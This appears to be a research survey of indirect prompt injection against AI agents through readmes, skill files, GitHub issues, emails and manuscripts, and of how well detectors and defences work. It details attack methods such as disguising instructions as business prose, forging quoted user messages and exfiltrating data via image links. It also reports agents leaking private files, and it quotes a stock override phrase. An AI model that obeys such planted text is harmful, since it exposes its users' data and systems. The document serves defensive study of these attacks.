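Ching-Yu Kao and colleagues tested planted readme instructions on a larger scale in *You Told Me to Do It*. They collected 500 readmes from real projects in five programming languages. In the setup or requirements section of each, they added a plausible instruction that would send a private file to an outside server. Claude Sonnet 3.7, working as an agent with access to files, a terminal and the network, had to carry out the installation. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private file left the machine. Each condition used 200 readmes drawn at random, and they repeated the draw three times.

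The attacks succeeded in up to 85% of cases. They worked about as well near the start of a file as near the end, and they still worked when the planted text was a small part of the file. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to treat as optional and skip.

An attacker can also move the instruction out of the readme and leave only a link to it. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, the agent uploaded the private file in six trials when the instruction was in the readme, and in all seven when it was one or two links away. It uploaded the file in only three trials each at four and five links. Requests to email the file succeeded in only one or two trials at any depth, perhaps because the model had learned to be careful with email.

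None of the 15 human reviewers identified a planted instruction. The reviewers, all from one European university and mostly with technical backgrounds, each read three readmes and marked any sentence that needed clarifying, revising or removing. They reported nothing abnormal in 24 of the 45 reviews and complained only of grammar or awkward phrasing in 18. In the other three, they had a vague sense of something inappropriate.

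The sample is small. If 18% of such people would spot the instruction, a group of 15 would still include nobody who did about one time in twenty. The researchers deliberately asked for comments on clarity and never mentioned security, to imitate ordinary reviewing. This gave participants a reason to read the text sentence by sentence, so skipping explains their failure less well than it explains why an engineer would miss a line in a licence. Some participants presumably read the instruction and took it for an ordinary setup step.

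Kao and colleagues also tried automatic checks. The table lists a few of them with the share of files each flagged as unsafe. The first two belong to LLM Guard, a toolkit of security filters, and the others are language models that the researchers asked whether each file was safe.

| Check | Clean readme | Instruction in the readme | Instruction in a linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for executable code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
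| Filter for prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| GPT o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |

GPT-4o and o3 each caught nine in ten of the instructions in the readme itself without flagging a clean file, so Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models miss most of these instructions understates how well these two did. All the published rates are multiples of a tenth, so they may rest on as few as ten files each. Both models did worse on instructions in linked files, presumably because they saw only the readme. The two filters are no use here, since they flag clean and poisoned files equally often. Installation guides are full of commands, and a rule against commands can't separate the legitimate ones from the injected ones.

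The agent in this study is old, but similar attacks work on later systems. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, July 2026) reports tests of production coding agents on twelve scenarios in which the attacker edits only a readme or another setup file. The agents reliably refused packages with blatantly misspelled names. More plausible names sometimes got through, and almost every agent missed instructions that kept the right name but fetched the package from an untrusted source. The same model could catch an attack in one coding tool and install the package in another. Most human reviewers would also have trouble with these edits, because a project may have good reasons to use its own package source.

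### Skill files

Agent skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for tasks such as editing slides. An agent loads the instructions when a user's request calls for them, and people exchange skills through online marketplaces. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took Anthropic's published skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server.

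The researchers then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Whenever it requested permission, they approved and told it not to ask again. That permission carried over to the backup script, which usually ran without Claude asking again, and Claude's closing summary described the upload as a backup. The result was the same whether the planted line was in the skill's short description or its main text. Claude's web version blocked the upload because it restricted network access, so the researchers changed the skill to put a link in Claude's answer. The link contained a password from the last slide, and clicking it would leak the password.

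Schmotz and colleagues demonstrated this with one edited skill, reported no success rate, and recruited no participants. They assume that users won't check every line of a long skill file and its scripts. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

Schmotz and colleagues make a more important point about detectors, many of which look for instructions in material that should contain only data. Every line of a skill file is an instruction, so whether a line is an attack depends on who benefits from it. They mention sharing a file with one's team and sharing it with outsiders, which look nearly the same on the page. The benchmark *Skill-Inject* (2026) includes such ambiguous cases by design. Across 23 skills, it has 30 injections that no agent should ever carry out and 41 that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the setting.

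### What length does to a detector

A planted instruction of 30 words makes up 15% of a 200-word email but only 0.6% of a 5,000-word licence. People lose patience with long files. Detectors that give the whole text a single score also work less well on them, because the harmless words dilute the signal.

In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested texts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, including research papers, government reports and long stretches of code. They found that leading detectors, mostly built for short texts, could not accurately tell whether a long text contained an injection. With standard attacks placed at random positions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still followed the planted instruction in 97% of cases on government reports and 92% on research papers. Larger models did better, though unevenly. GPT-4.1 followed it in 3% to 21% of cases on papers, reports, news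 and questions that draw on several documents, but in 73% when the task was to continue a long piece of code.

Their own defence looks for injected instructions within a document instead of judging whether the whole document is suspicious. It gives the document to a separate model, tells that model to do whatever the text says, and has it produce a single token. The model's attention weights measure how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, so if the text contains an instruction, the weights should be highest on its words. The program smooths the weights, groups neighbouring peaks, and deletes the words in the group with the highest peak if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several instructions. A more compelling injection should stand out more clearly in the weights.

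The attack success rate on the Llama model fell to 4% or less on every set of documents, and cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds. When there was no attack, the model did its tasks as well as before. The test documents were meant to be summarised or searched. Geng and colleagues did not test readmes or skill files, which contain many instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. A program that deletes whatever a model would obey might delete the installation steps and leave the planted line, or delete both.

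### Splitting a file into windows

The usual remedy for dilution is to cut the document into short, overlapping windows, score each one, and use the highest score as the document's score. A 30-word instruction makes up under 1% of a 5,000-word document but most of a 50-word window.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested how document length affects a detector for planted instructions that wait for a trigger. The test used excerpts from Hillary Clinton's emails at seven lengths from 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each length and the attack placed in the middle. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, fell only from 1.0000 at 20 words to 0.9978 at 2,000. At every length, the detector could catch at least 95% of the attacks without flagging any of the 500 clean documents.

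A threshold low enough to catch every attack also flagged 0.2% of clean documents at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000 words, although the rate did not rise steadily in between.

Much of that increase would be expected because longer texts contain more windows. If each window independently has a small chance p of triggering a false alarm, a clean document with n windows triggers at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The detector used windows of 15, each starting 5 after the last. If those numbers are words, a 20-word text has 2 windows and a 2,000-word text has 398. With p at one in a thousand, the formula gives 0.2% for the short text and about 33% for the long one, close to the measured figures. The agreement is partly luck, since overlapping windows aren't independent and the researchers chose a new threshold for each length. But the formula shows why a longer file needs a stricter threshold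 for each window, which lets more attacks through.

In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long texts, splitting the text into larger pieces made most detectors miss more attacks, while smaller pieces made them raise more false alarms. No detector balanced the two kinds of error well at any size.

Some detectors' results also depend on the length of the text. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors for legal contracts. One test used passages from the middle of contracts, starting at two tokens and growing in 24 steps. Most detectors flagged almost nothing. Two flagged nearly everything once the passage reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than many sentences. Another flagged many of the short passages, but its rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Cutting a file into small windows for that last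 detector will cause many alarms that the uncut file would not have caused.

Splitting also removes context. Someone who read the whole licence in Tracebit's readme would find a command to a coding agent clearly out of place among clauses about copyright, but a detector that processes 15 words at a time can't use the rest of the licence to spot the mismatch. For plain-prose injections, the window may contain nothing unusual. "Run the backup script after editing" is a normal line in a skill file, whether it is read alone or with the rest of the file.

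### An issue that led an agent into private repositories

In attacks through public issues, the injected text is often short, and people miss it because they never look at it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated this. GitHub offers a tool server that lets agents read issues, open repositories and propose code changes in a user's account. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

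The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They posted an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for an agent in visible text. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request on the Pacman project. A pull request is a proposed change, and anyone can read one on a public project. This one disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

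The attack did not exploit a flaw in GitHub's server. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool use by default, though many users choose to allow everything. Each step was within the access that the account's owner had given the agent, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem on its side. It recommended monitoring, which it sells, and limiting an agent to one repository per session. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning data passing between its tool server and public repositories for credentials such as access keys. This guards against one common kind of theft, but it would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary and a moving plan rather than credentials.

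### The issue title that reached Cline's triage agent

The Cline incident did real damage. Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to triage new GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 with permission to execute commands, and the program that launched it copied the issue's title directly into its prompt.

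In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an attacker could therefore write an issue title telling the agent to install a piece of software, which would run inside the project's own automation. From there, the attacker could tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and so steal the keys for publishing new versions. Those keys also worked for the main releases. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude obeyed the title in every attempt.

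Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and wrote again three times over the following weeks, without getting a proper answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent the same day, stopped its release process from reusing stored files, and replaced its keys. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working keys for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had revoked all the old keys.

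Cline had deleted the wrong key, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The new version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, and revoked the exposed key.

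LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a security company's blog, reports about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. That isn't a count of machines, since automated systems also download packages and some people download them more than once. Cline maintains that nobody received malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were never affected, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, classes the release as malicious code. Cline's own program was unchanged and OpenClaw is not malware, but people got an agent they hadn't asked for with wide access to their computers, and the holder of the key could have shipped something much worse.

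The evidence that the theft began with an issue title is good but circumstantial. Khan saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but does not claim proof. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an analysis of the incident, identifies the issue as number 8904 and traces the wording of its title to a public repository where Khan had been testing the attack. The title began like a complaint about performance, then stated that a helper tool had to be installed first.

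Anyone who opened Cline's list of issues could read that title, but the agent started as soon as somebody posted an issue, so a maintainer who saw the title an hour later would have been too late.

### What a filter could strip from an issue

A hidden-text filter would have let the Cline title through. A title is plain text with no font size, colour or position to check, so a filter could remove only invisible Unicode characters from it. The same is true of support tickets and most of what an agent's tools return. When an agent requests an issue from GitHub's tool server, it gets the text itself, not a rendered page.

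The body of an issue can contain hidden text, because GitHub lets people write it in Markdown, which can include HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for such text. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of them were in issues. More than half targeted a specific agent that the project ran, usually for triage. Nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project's setup. Four of the 43 targeted Gemini CLI's repository.

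The two researchers then replayed each of the 43 attacks against five current models, using imitation tools that recorded the actions each model attempted. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna followed eight of them. The other four models followed none, although for Claude Opus 5.5 this was partly because it returned no answer to 22 of the items, which also leaves those issues untriaged. With the HTML comments removed, no model followed any of the attacks. Stripping therefore works against attacks that use hidden comments, at least in a test where each model gave a single response.

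Nakibly and Babo's count of 43 deliberately excludes visible text, including injections in titles, so it would not include the issue that reached Cline's agent, whatever its effects. They also searched one month of GitHub activity for stock phrases in both visible and hidden text. After they removed owners' posts and the output of AI review tools, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false matches, many of them people discussing prompt injection or quoting examples. That suggests openly worded attacks are rare on GitHub, but it is weak evidence about attacks written as ordinary requests, such as one to install a helper tool.

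## An email written as ordinary business prose

A maintainer who read the Cline issue title to the end would at least have found it odd, but an email's sender can word an instruction to an AI assistant so that it reads like a request to a colleague. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed such an attack in June 2025. The attack, EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams.

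### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats for related passages and giving them to a language model along with the question. Anyone outside the company can add to that material by sending an email. Microsoft screened such text with a classifier trained to recognise injections. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Aim got past the classifier by phrasing the instructions as if they were for the person who received the email and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot.

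The email then sat in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot about a related subject. To make a match more likely, Aim wrote a long email with headings such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the same instructions under each. Once Copilot retrieved a passage, the model had an outsider's text next to the company's own documents. It wrote the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. Another line told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the answer did not name its source.

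Microsoft had two more safeguards against data leaving this way. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but missed those written in a less common Markdown form. The user's browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, so the data reached the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

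Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected and that customers did not need to do anything. Neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of a real attack that had used the flaw.

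Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attackers disguised their instructions as normal business content. The disguise was in the wording, so a hidden-text filter would have found nothing to remove, although accounts of the attack, including theirs, often call the instructions hidden.

The disguise also had limits. Aim's published example repeated one request under every heading and asked for the most sensitive information in the surrounding material, which a careful reader would probably have found strange. But the attack worked even if the recipient never opened the email.

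The changes Reddy and Gujral describe do not depend on recognising the wording. Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common form of link from incoming outside content, and companies can reportedly restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that an outside email directed the model to the company's internal data. Aim offers a product based on this idea.

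### Instructions without a command

A passage works as an instruction to an agent if reading it makes the agent do something it would not otherwise have done. The passage may be a command, but it may also state a procedure, report an approval or supply a missing detail.

Suppose someone organising an office picnic gets an email containing the sentence "The final headcount goes to Dana in facilities on Thursday." The organiser learns who needs the number and when. If the organiser has asked an assistant to take care of anything outstanding for the picnic, and the assistant has the headcount in a spreadsheet and a tool for sending email, it may well send Dana the number. It may do this even though the sentence contains no imperative and doesn't mention an assistant. The organiser wanted the number sent, but an attacker could write the same kind of sentence with their own address in place of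 Dana's and a customer list in place of the headcount.

A hidden-text filter doesn't remove the sentence because it is in ordinary type. A classifier that looks for commands to an AI finds none, and an organiser who reads the email sees a routine notice. Deleting all such sentences would defeat the purpose of giving an assistant access to email. EchoLeak was a less extreme case because its email did contain commands, though they appeared to address a person.

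Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that looking for instructions hidden in data is too narrow. If an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it, the agent needs to know whether the approval is real. The paper draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, such as who may send it, to whom, and on what conditions. An attacker makes a false claim about the setting that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

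Suppose an agent receives exactly the same email in two situations, one where the approval is real and one where an attacker invented it, and cannot check which it is in. It must act with the same probability p in both, so it carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. An agent that fell for only 5% of such forgeries would refuse 95% of the genuine requests.

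The argument applies only to claims the agent cannot verify. The agent can often ask the user, check the company's records or authenticate the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not show how often indistinguishable cases arise.

### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attacks on its own products have changed. Early attackers could put direct instructions in a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to follow these, attackers turned to social engineering, which means manipulating people through false pretences.

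OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The sender follows up on some restructuring materials, lists a few action items, and asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the new employee process. That request helped the attacker because it invited the agent to follow up every source. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts or say whether the text was visible. Unlike Aim, the sender mentioned the recipient's assistant and claimed that it had full authorisation, which a careful reader could have questioned.

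Some companies sell "AI firewalls", which sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary before the agent reads it. OpenAI believes these rarely catch fully developed attacks, because the firewall would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The picnic email, for example, doesn't show whether Dana works in facilities.

OpenAI tries to limit the damage an attack can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer-service employee can issue. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a check called Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. People approve most of what agents ask them, but here they can at least see what data would be sent. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail before this check because of the model's training, though it gives no rate.

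### Detectors and context-matched wording

Several experiments have compared openly worded attacks with ones that match their surroundings. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) used 45 tasks in finance, law and general question answering, and had a model write injections in the vocabulary and style of each document. One was a sentence in an earnings report that presented "sell" as the recommendation most consistent with the firm's risk framework. The detector was a language model given three examples of openly worded injections and two clean texts.

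*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) altered the plan that a web agent keeps in its memory, either by inserting the attacker's goal directly or by aligning that goal with the user's task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested wordings meant to plant text in an assistant's long-term memory, from indirect hints to open requests to save the text.

| Source | Measure | Explicit or direct wording | Context-matched or indirect wording |
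|---|---|---|---|
| Pai | Attacks detected, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Pai | Attacks detected, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |
| Pai | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Pai | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.4% | 65.9% |
| *Context manipulation attacks* | Attacks that succeeded, opinion tasks | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| *Context manipulation attacks* | Attacks that succeeded, factual tasks | 0% | 18.7% |
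| *Hidden in Memory* | Text planted, GPT-5.4 | 97.5% | 8.3% |
| *Hidden in Memory* | Text planted, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% | 0% |

Wording that matches its context clearly helps an attacker avoid detection, as the BrowseSafe++ results for less explicit attack types also suggested, but its effect on the agent is mixed. A hint may be enough to shift an opinion or a recommendation, since the agent is already weighing reasons, while a specific action such as saving a note seems to need a clear request. Kao and colleagues likewise found that agents ignored suggestions in readme files but followed commands. An attacker who wants the agent to act therefore needs wording that is clear enough for the agent to follow and ordinary enough to escape the detector. Aim's email met both conditions by giving a clear command that seemed to be addressed to the human recipient.

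In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attackers succeeded 3.4% of the time on average, whether they openly tried to override the agent's rules or embedded the attack in legitimate-looking content. Each approach was tried more than 50,000 times. But the competition's example of embedding is an ordinary email with a fake voice-memo transcript that still explicitly orders the assistant to open a garage door.

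Adding one context-matched example from each field to the detector's instructions raised its detection rate on these attacks from 54.8% to 90.4% with Gemini, but only from 11.1% to 19.4% with Llama. A capable model can evidently learn from examples to detect these attacks, at least when the test attacks come from the same generator as the examples.

Dedicated detectors have a similar weakness. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them on new kinds of attack. They missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the test. In every case, the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average estimated probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so a slightly lower threshold would catch few of them.

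Biswas attributes the misses to the detectors reacting to harmful subject matter, such as a scam, much more than to the presence of an instruction inside a document. Truncation may be a simpler explanation for some misses. Biswas put each instruction at the end of an email or table and cut the input to 512 tokens, so the detector would not have received the instruction in any longer document.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested detectors on a harder problem, using 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had not granted, such as a policy allowing the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the clause was neutral. Two of Meta's detectors had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of the neutral clauses also invited a reply from the assistant, so the emails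 alone hardly show which version is the attack, because that depends on what the user has allowed.

Paraphrasing retrieved text before the agent reads it did better, and it does not require identifying the attack. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) found that paraphrasing cut the success of context-matched attacks by 55% to 84%, depending on the model. It works on both visible and hidden text. It did not eliminate the attacks on weaker models, and an accurate paraphrase of the picnic email would still include the request to send the headcount to Dana.

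### Newer models

Many of these results come from small or superseded models, and newer models resist planted text better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attempts to override the user's task largely failed against GPT-5, which often replied that it needed more details. Text that looked like expected content, such as payment instructions in a bill, was harder to tell from legitimate material. In *AgentCanary* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted injections well. Qwen 3.5-397B was more vulnerable to some wording, and replacing an "ignore" message with one marked as important raised the attack rate from 0.6% to 24.9%. Fixed injections almost never worked against Anthropic's latest models in the Trajectory Labs test.

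Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted nearly all of the original business emails, sending an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases when the user had asked only for a summary or something similar. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model revise the emails, in three runs of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. Sonnet had flagged one of the original emails as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation in a revised version as the user's instruction.

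The attacking model had advantages a stranger would lack, including the assistant's instructions and feedback on each attempt, and any email sent counted as a success, even a harmless one. But the best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, so an attacker could practise on one assistant and use the result on another. A defender could block this method by checking whether the quoted message is in the user's sent mail, without having to judge the wording.

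Clear limits from the user helped too. In 100 email threads without any attacker, a colleague combined an authorised request with one that required writing to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 65% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

General training against injections is a less reliable substitute. Meta's SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist them, sent unauthorised replies to 85% of the neutral business emails, while the original model did so for 50%.

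### Phishing emails for a person and an assistant

Criminals now write phishing emails with one message for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI system. In the best-documented cases from 2026, they hid the message meant for the AI system. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The email looked like internal correspondence and included a password-protected attachment and its password. If the recipient overlooked the email, a hidden instruction could make their assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

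Barracuda found that attackers often hide such instructions using HTML comments, invisible styling, zero-width characters and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A hidden-text filter would remove the first three but leave a Base64 string visible.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another October campaign, which targeted financial controllers with invoices for about $88,000. The senders posed as the company's founders or chief executive and included an invented reply chain. They hid an instruction for email agents in white, one-pixel type and invisible Unicode characters. A filter would easily remove the instruction, but the reply chain would remain. An invented earlier message was also what most often persuaded Sonnet 4.6, so the visible text alone might mislead an agent that handles invoices.

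Some attackers hide text that contains no instructions. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* describes phishing emails padded with hidden passages from an unrelated newsletter, which the senders hoped would make an AI-based filter judge the message harmless. A detector looking for commands would find none, but a hidden-text filter would remove the passages. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injection attacks their company, Sublime, sees in real email are attempts to get AI security tools to judge a message harmless.

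Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reports that the security company Permiso also used text in an email to plant false alerts in Copilot's summaries, and found the alerts much more convincing once they appeared in the assistant's own interface. Researchers in a similar test described by ReversingLabs used invisible type, but an email that openly warns of a security problem could produce the same summary.

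So far, the clear examples of visible plain-prose injections in email have come from researchers rather than criminals. This is weak evidence that criminals rarely use them, because security companies can scan for invisible type, but an email like Aim's would pass the same scan as ordinary business mail. If somebody reported it, an analyst might classify it as ordinary fraud.

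## Hidden instructions in papers sent to peer review

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, offers the strongest case for removing hidden text. A careful reader can miss a prompt injection in an email if it looks like ordinary business. But a sentence in a scientific paper that orders the reviewer to write only praise would stand out, so authors who plant one have to hide it.

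### The preprints and their authors

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) made the practice widely known. It described 17 preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review) containing instructions, in white or extremely small type, that asked AI tools for good reviews. The preprints' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary by Zhicheng Lin, reports 18 such preprints.

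Both counts are minimums. Anyone could look for the instructions in the arXiv preprints, because arXiv encourages authors to upload source files and keeps old versions. Conferences receive PDFs, which outsiders often can't inspect.

Some authors defended themselves. A professor at Waseda University, quoted by the news site iAfrica, called the prompts a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI although conferences forbid it. According to Lin, one author planned to withdraw the paper and another called the prompt a test of whether reviewers followed the rules. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, quotes an anonymous author who believed that an AI-written review had already cost them one paper. They compared the prompt to putting hot sauce in a lunch a colleague keeps stealing. The defence is weak because a test of reviewers only needs the AI to leave some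 harmless trace, and these prompts asked for praise. The anonymous author conceded that a neutral prompt would have been safer and said they hadn't thought of it at the time.

On 11 July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* that calls such prompts scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer is also breaking the rules. It compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML had found a handful of cases among the papers it had already accepted. It let those acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to its oversight committee. Another conference rejected the anonymous author's paper without review. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, note that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, now also classes hidden instructions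 to AI systems as misconduct.

### Why these authors had to hide the text

Several conditions held at once, starting with somebody reading the paper before the decision was final. A submission usually goes to several reviewers, so even if one hands it to a chatbot, another may not.

That reader would also recognise the sentence as an injection, because a research paper has no innocent reason to demand a positive review. A request to send a headcount to facilities would be harder to recognise, since such requests are normal in email.

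A reader who finds a hidden instruction can also take action against the paper. Reviewers may not know who wrote it, but the organisers do, and they can reject it or report the author. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer rejected a paper in 2026 after finding a hidden instruction in it. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, and the conversion exposed the text. He thought the paper's authors had planted it, but the conference had.

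An author who hides a prompt wants to mislead the person using the AI. The anonymous author said the point was to be sneaky, because a reviewer who notices the prompt can easily work around it.

Authors can also hide text, since they produce the PDF and control its colours, sizes and fonts. The attacker who reached Cline's triage agent couldn't style an issue title to hide its text, but didn't need to, because the agent acted before a maintainer could and anyone can open an issue from a throwaway account.

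Job applications nearly meet the same conditions. The applicant gives a name and controls the file, and a recruiter who saw a line telling software to recommend the candidate would probably discard the application. Many CVs may never reach a recruiter, but the prompt helps only if it gets the CV shortlisted, which is when somebody is most likely to read it. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found 67 CVs containing instructions to AI systems, and 65 of them hid the text.

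That 97% is the share of CVs with instructions that hid them, not the share of all CVs that contain instructions. Murray found the documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which favours the kind of wording people hide. Most CVs are also stored in employers' systems, where a search engine can't find them. His sample would also miss a CV that claims in ordinary sentences to match every job requirement.

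### How far the instructions move a review

The effect depends heavily on the model and on what the reviewer asks it to do. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, gave a range of models 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, each preceded by two plain sentences that called the paper really good and asked for high scores. GPT-5-mini's share of ratings at borderline accept or better rose from 54% to 100%, and a hostile version of the sentences lowered it to zero. Human reviewers had given such ratings 43% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share had little room to rise because it already gave such ratings to 94% of the papers.

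The hidden instructions hardly changed the ratings from three open models, but more than half of these models' reviews gave ratings that don't exist on the conference's form. Keuper suggests that the models best at following instructions may be the easiest to manipulate.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request for a positive review raised the average score of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested the wording from the real preprints and could not show that it worked, since the model already wrote enthusiastic reviews without it. The model also kept listing weaknesses after the prompt told it not to. Lin found no effect when the user asked the model for criticism.

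Li, Xiong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 12 models and 898 papers. They used a font altered so that a person sees something like a copyright notice while software extracts an order to give only a positive review. With Gemini 3 Flash, the order raised the scores of about three-quarters of the papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, and brought about two-thirds of them to 8 or higher. With GPT-5.4, it raised the scores of 9.5% of such papers and brought fewer than 2% to 8 or higher. Some of that 9.5% may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most recent of the 12, was about as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Flash, so newer models were not reliably safer. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the order worked better at the end of the paper than at the beginning,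 and repeating it made no consistent difference.

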